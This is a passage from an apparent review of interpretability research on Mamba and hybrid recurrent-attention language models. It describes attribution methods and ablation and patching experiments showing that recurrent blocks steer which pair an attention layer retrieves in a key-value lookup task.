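- *LaTIM* (2025) splits a Mamba layer's output into contributions from individual tokens. Its results suggest that Mamba may forget details in long texts because its focus on the relevant tokens is sparse and fades with distance.
- *MambaLRP* (2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation. The standard rules fail to preserve the total relevance in some parts of a Mamba layer, so it replaces them there.
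- *MambaLIFT* (2026) is an attribution method for an image model that, like integrated gradients, works with a reference input.
- *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) uses the implicit weights to decide which parts of a long video a hybrid model can discard.

Ali and colleagues' gradient version matched the outlines of objects in photographs better than *MambaLRP* did, but this mainly tests plausibility. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that few studies have examined explanation methods for Mamba in depth. Integrated gradients needs no special version for these models because the gradient already includes the recurrent state.

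### What each kind of layer carries

Developers combine the two kinds of layer because recurrent layers track a long text efficiently, while attention layers retrieve exact content (*Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, 2026). Zeng and colleagues found that the two also depend on each other, because the recurrent layers can determine which parts of the text an attention layer attends to.

In one experiment, hybrid models received a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and had to give the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, each attention layer follows a block of three recurrent layers. The fifth attention layer was the first to retrieve the answer, and 83% of its attention went to the right pair, so an attention map of this layer would appear to explain the answer completely.

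Zeng and colleagues then switched off the recurrent operations in the block just before that attention layer. The layer's attention on the right pair fell from 83% to 6%, and the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one fell by about half. The model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers retrieved the answer instead, so its correct answers didn't depend on the earlier layer attending to the right pair.

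The researchers also tested what the block normally does by running the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copying the block's output at the last token from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question instead of the second's. Copying only the block's recurrent state just before the last token had the same effect, while copying the states of two earlier blocks had no effect.

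The recurrent state therefore carried which key the question had asked for, and it influenced the answer by setting the attention layer's query. When Zeng and colleagues left the block out of the query computation alone, the layer picked the right pair in about half of the prompts, but when they left it out of the key computation alone, the layer always picked the right pair. The attention map shows which pair the model looked up, but not the route by which the question determined that choice. Attention maps had a similar gap in the question-answering LSTMs of 2020, where the question's last recurrent state set the attention over the passage.

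The same arrangement appeared in Granite 4.0, which IBM trained separately and built from a different kind of recurrent layer. The researchers removed the corresponding blocks from the 7B Granite model and inserted the block from Qwen3.5-9B, using linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy rose from 0% to 94% without retraining either model.

Models differ greatly in how much they need these blocks. Removing the block before the first successful attention layer reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0% in Granite 4.0 1B. In Qwen3.5-27B, several blocks shared the task, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%, whereas removing them in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reduced accuracy to 34%.

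Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell to 1% without its first recurrent block, but returned to 100% when Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with a linear function that processed each token separately. The task evidently didn't require the block to carry information from earlier tokens. Looking up one of eight pairs is also a narrow task, so the experiments can't show how much of an ordinary text's influence travels through the recurrent layers.

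Hybrids also complicate the methods that work well for transformers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete a passage by blocking all attention to it, but in a hybrid the recurrent state would still contain information from the passage. Removing the passage from the prompt and running the model again would avoid this problem.

The same issue may have affected Nguyen and Salim's experiment on false claims. Four of their ten models were Qwen3.5 hybrids, in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent. Those layers could still carry the claim forward when the attention scores were lowered, and none of the four models improved by more than a percentage point. But Llama 3.2 3B has no recurrent layers and didn't improve either, so recurrence can't be the only reason the intervention failed.
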